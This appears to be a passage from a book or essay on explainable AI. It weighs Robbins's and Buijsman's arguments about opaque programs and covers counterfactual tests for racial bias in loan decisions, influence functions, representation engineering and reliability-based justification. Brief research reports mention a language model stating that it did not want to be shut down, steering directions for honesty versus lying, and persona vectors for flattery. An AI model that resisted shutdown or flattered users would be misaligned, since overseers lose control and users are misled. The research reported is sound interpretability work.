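Robbins's loan example leads to the dilemma. If the explanation for a refusal is that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, a loan officer should throw out the decision. An approval based on low debt compared with savings and a high income compared with rent seems fine. But the officer can only tell the good explanation from the bad one by knowing which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that a bank that knows this could write those considerations into a program by hand, and wouldn't need machine learning. If the bank doesn't know, the explanation can't help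 it judge the decision.

He concludes that nobody should use opaque programs for decisions that need an explanation, such as loans and prison sentences. Whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it could do, not on whether a person or a program makes it. For example, he expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. He would still allow opaque programs to flag suspicious card payments and moles, because the customer can confirm the payment and a doctor will biopsy the mole.

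Robbins also defends a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He says the program cannot cause harm, but admits in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and miss cases they would otherwise have caught. So it can be hard to tell which decisions are harmless enough to go unexplained.

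### Judging reasons without knowing the rule

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people can often judge a decision even if they can't write a rule for making it. We can tell whether someone has recognised a cat for the right reasons, and whether a driver made a sensible decision, but nobody has written a complete set of rules for either.

Loans are a harder case for Buijsman, because banks have long written lending rules by hand. But even a complete list of acceptable considerations isn't a rule. The bank still needs weights and cut-offs to decide, for example, whether to lend to an applicant who has little debt but spends most of her income on rent. It could get them by training, as Samuel did for the terms he had listed by hand in his checkers program. Robbins could fairly answer that he has no objection to a short weighted sum of approved considerations,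 because it isn't opaque. But he would then be giving up the claim that a bank that knows the right considerations has no use for machine learning.

A stronger reply to Robbins is that people can know that some considerations are forbidden without knowing a rule good enough to use. A loan officer who learns that a refusal depended on race can overturn it, even if nobody at the bank could write a rule that predicts who will repay. The judge in Robbins's example can likewise reject a label based on skin colour without having a formula for risk. A list of forbidden considerations wouldn't be enough to write the bank's program, because countless programs avoid them all, including one that approves everybody. An explanation can therefore be useful to someone who couldn't have written the program.

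But a list of forbidden considerations can only justify rejecting a decision. If the officer finds none of them in an explanation, the decision may still be bad, because the program might have refused someone for a reason nobody had thought to forbid, such as being short.

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, accepts that a user could reject a loan refusal if an explanation showed that race was important. He objects that a bank would normally leave race out of the inputs, and the program could then learn to use an address, a name or some combination of facts that nobody would recognise as a substitute for race. This is a serious practical problem about whether people can detect a forbidden consideration, but the original dilemma would have made explanations redundant even if they could.

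In the same paper, Robbins divides outputs into those people can check independently and those they can't. You can look at a picture to see whether it contains a cat, and a biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous. He thinks explaining such an output might teach researchers something but has no ethical value, because it's better to check the output itself. Nobody can check whether a hiring program chose the best candidate, since the others never did the job. An explanation would be more valuable there, but Robbins doubts that current methods can provide one, because we can't tell whether the explanations they produce match what the program did.

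In practice, people check only some of the outputs they could check. A doctor does a biopsy if the program labels a mole suspicious, but if it labels a cancerous mole harmless, the patient may go home without one. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have done so.

### Checking a loan decision for race

An engineer can check whether a forbidden factor affected a decision by changing only that factor in the input, running the program again and comparing the two decisions. The engineer doesn't need to know how the program works or what rule it should follow.

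Suppose a bank's program adds 0.5 points for every $10,000 of income, subtracts 0.8 for every $10,000 of debt, and subtracts 1 if the applicant lives in the Northside district. It approves anyone who scores at least 1. The engineer can't see this formula. A Black applicant from Northside earns $50,000 and owes $10,000, and the engineer tries several changes to the application.

| Application | Score | Decision |
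|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.7 | Refuse |
| Race changed to white | 0.7 | Refuse |
| Income raised to $56,000 | 1.0 | Approve |
| District changed to Southside | 1.7 | Approve |

Changing the applicant's race makes no difference, which proves that the program didn't use the recorded race in this decision. But changing the district turns the refusal into an approval. Suppose 80% of the bank's Black applicants and 10% of its white applicants live in Northside. If they all had this applicant's income and debt, the program would refuse 80% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white ones.

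Buijsman describes the philosopher James Woodward's view that a good explanation shows what would happen under many changes. By running more versions of the application, the engineer could find that someone with $10,000 of debt needs an income of $56,000 in Northside but only $36,000 in Southside. A regulator could act on this difference without knowing anything else about the program.

This method also deals with part of Robbins's worry about substitutes for race. If the bank knows its applicants' races, it can compare refusal rates by race and find a difference even if nobody can identify the combination of facts that caused it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reports that the philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly argues that people can find discrimination by looking at outcomes, without an explanation of the program.

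The engineer can also train a second program to guess applicants' races from the loan program's inputs. If the inputs together contained no information about race, no combination of them could substitute for it. If the second program guesses better than chance, possible substitutes exist, though the loan program may not use them. If it guesses no better than chance, a better program might still find a substitute.

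But a difference in refusal rates doesn't prove that the program uses a substitute for race. Black applicants might have lower incomes on average, and the bank may regard income as an acceptable consideration. The bank should therefore compare applicants with similar incomes and debts. But if it also compares only people from the same district, the results won't show the effect of Northside. So somebody has to decide which considerations are acceptable, as Robbins said, but they don't have to know how much each one should count.

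Some unfairness has nothing to do with a program's reasons. Robbins gives the example of a mole detector that is worse at recognising cancer on dark skin, even though it doesn't count dark skin as a reason to call a mole harmless. People can discover this by measuring its accuracy separately for each skin tone.

### Tracing an output to training examples

An engineer who discovers the effect of Northside will probably want to know where the program learned it. Training-data attribution is a way to find out. It takes the trained program, its training examples and one output, and lists the examples that affected that output most. The list might show that the refusal depended heavily on loans that one branch had refused years earlier. Lillicrap and Kording proposed explaining how a network was trained, and this method does so for a single output.

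The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the program again without it. Doing this for each of 100,000 past loans, at an hour per training run, would take more than 11 years on one machine. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They work because a correction for one example also changes the output for similar ones, as in the spam filter.

If the engineer makes a training example z count slightly more, the error on a new case t changes at a rate of about −g(t)·H⁻¹g(z). Here g(z) lists how quickly the error on z changes as each of the program's weights changes, and g(t) is the same list for t. H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, brings the estimate closer to zero when the rest of the data tightly constrains the relevant weights. A negative result means that the training example reduces the error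 on the new case.

Koh and Liang tested this in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) with a model trained on patient records to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Of the 24 young children in the training data, three had returned. The researchers removed 20 who had not, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then wrongly predicted that many other children would return. For one of these mistakes, the influence function gave the four children 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

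Someone could have found this fault without knowing the right rule for predicting who returns to hospital. But the model was a logistic regression, like the spam filter, and the researchers already knew what was wrong. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that influence estimates can be poor for deep networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which often isn't true for networks with hidden layers.

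There may also be no short list of past loans that explains a decision. If a program learned something from ten nearly identical loans, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would get a low score even though the ten together determined the decision.

Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They asked which training passages had most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. For a small model, most of these passages shared words with the statement. For the largest model, they were more often about related themes, such as survival.

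A training passage can influence a model's answer without containing that answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while an influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give that fact as an answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a text-search tool that takes seconds to find exact matches for a model's output in trillions of words of training text. A match can show that the model may have copied a sentence, but not that the matching document caused the output.

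Chance also affects a network's answers, so training it twice on the same data can produce different ones. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) considers how a training example changes the range of answers over many training runs. That is more informative for someone choosing training data, but less informative for an applicant refused by one particular network.

### Finding and steering broad properties

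Attribution graphs trace the steps that lead to one answer. Representation engineering looks for a pattern in a network's internal activity that correlates with a broad property, such as honesty. Dan Hendrycks, who criticised the search for complete mechanisms, co-wrote *Representation Engineering* (2023), which gave the approach its name.

Researchers start with two sets of examples, such as a language model's activity when it is told to answer honestly and when it is told to lie. They look for a direction that separates the two. Suppose a layer has only two units, and their average activity is (4, 2) for honest answers and (1, 3) for lies. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, −1). The score for new activity is then three times its first number minus its second. The honest average scores 10, the lying average scores 0, and the midpoint is 5. Activity of (2,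 2) scores 4, so it is slightly closer to the average for lies.

Researchers can also steer the model by adding some of this direction to its activity. Adding half of it to (2, 2) gives (3.5, 1.5), which scores 9. If the model's answers then become more honest, the direction affects its behaviour rather than just correlating with it. Researchers need only examples that differ in the property, which are often much easier to produce than a written rule for telling whether a statement is true.

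However, the direction may represent something else that differs between the examples. If every instruction to lie mentions a villain, the researchers may have found a direction for villains. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reported that the effect of steering varied greatly between prompts, and that for some properties it was often the opposite of what was intended.

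Another problem, Buijsman notes, is that changing internal features can alter a network's behaviour in unexpected ways, because its parts interact so much. Runjin Chen and colleagues found such side effects in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which studied properties such as flattery. Steering a finished model away from flattery made it flatter people less, but could also make it worse at other tasks. It worked better to steer the model towards flattery during training, so that training would change the weights less in that direction, and then remove the steering. They could also use the direction to identify training data likely to make a model flatter people more.

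A bank could try something similar with a neural network that approves loans. It would compare the network's activity for Black and white applicants and look for a direction that separates them. Finding one would show that the network contains information about race, but not that it uses that information. To test that, the bank could remove the direction from the activity and see which decisions change. If none do, the network might still be using race in a form that the comparison missed.

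### Using a program because it is reliable

Some philosophers and ethicists think that a good enough track record can justify using a program that nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories that turned out to be wrong. London therefore thinks it matters more to test whether a treatment or a program works than to explain how it works.

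Buijsman answers that a doctor who can't say how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it: the patient was in pain, and aspirin had helped similar patients. A program that gives only a diagnosis leaves out the reasons another doctor would use to check it.

According to Pedeferri's summary *Against Interpretability* (2021), Krishnan regards explanations as a means to other goals, such as fairness, and thinks people should use whatever achieves those goals best. The check for race supports her view, since comparing refusal rates can reveal a problem that an explanation of a single decision would miss.

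Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They argue that doctors are justified in believing its results if a reliable process produced them. They give four signs of reliability:

- Developers have compared the program's results with known solutions and experiments.
- The results don't depend on some accidental feature of the model.
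- The methods used to build the program have a good record.
- Experts in the field have assessed the program.

They also object that a tool for explaining an opaque program may itself be opaque, so people would need another tool to explain it. Buijsman replies that this isn't true of every tool. Anyone can understand raising an applicant's income and running the program again, and the result correctly describes what the program does. He accepts that a heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that influenced the output, is easier to misread. It may mark a shovel when the program was responding only to the shovel's colour.

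Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a program's reliability determines what doctors should do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Doctors who trust the prediction can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Tests support claims about reliability only for cases like those tested. If a program is right about 3,000 randomly chosen patients in a row, its error rate on similar patients is probably below 0.1%, because a program with a 0.1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of such a run. The result is much weaker evidence about patients from a different hospital, or about a rare group. For example, if 2% of the patients in a test have dark skin, a mole detector could be wrong about 30% of them and 2% of everyone else and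 still have an overall accuracy of 97.4%.

Some failures are so unusual that nobody thinks to test for them. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the motorway. Someone who knew that the software relied mainly on colour and shape might have thought of the moon in advance. Explanations have limits too, because people usually check them on a sample of cases, but an explanation can suggest which unusual cases to test next.

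People can also be wrong about how reliable a program is. COMPAS's predictions were right for only about 66% of people in Broward County, but Durán and Jongsma describe it as highly accurate.

Even an accurate program may not lead to accurate decisions if people make the final choice. Buijsman describes a study in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a program that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the program, they usually kept their own answer. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those given a program with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy. The recruiters with the more accurate program put in less effort.

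Explanations don't reliably fix this. Buijsman acknowledges that in most studies, telling people which facts most influenced a program's output, or what would have changed it, hardly improved their decisions. It didn't help them predict the program's outputs either, so he suspects that they hadn't really understood it. In a few studies, explanations designed to make an answer easier to check did stop people from relying on the program too much. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate.

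Buijsman suggests giving opaque programs jobs in which nobody has to explain their outputs. At one health insurer, a program scores each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without help from the program, so someone can explain every refusal. The insurer checks a sample of the automatic payments. This arrangement largely follows Robbins's advice while still using an opaque program. But people whose claims go to an employee may have to wait longer, and the employee can't tell them why the program didn't pay immediately. The insurer would still need to check whether a forbidden factor, such as race, affects who has to wait.
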